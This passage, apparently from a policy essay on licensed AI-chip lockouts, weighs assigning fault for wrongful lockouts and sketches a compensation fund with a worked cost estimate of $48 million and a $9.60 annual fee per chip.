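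The fairest rule would charge whoever caused the lockout: the maker for faulty firmware, the regulator for wrongly refusing a license, and the owner for ignoring a renewal warning. But settling who was at fault would take months. And a maker that had to pay for every false lockout, but nothing when the lock failed to engage as it should, would have a reason to make the lock less strict.

A compensation fund could pay owners first and recover the money from the responsible party later. If all 100,000 chips stopped for ten days, the loss at $2 per chip-hour would be $48 million. If that happened once in 50 years, an annual fee of $9.60 per chip would cover the loss on average, though the fund would need insurance in case a lockout happened before it had collected enough. The payments would replace only the rental value of the chips, so a hospital that depends on them would still need its own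 insurance.
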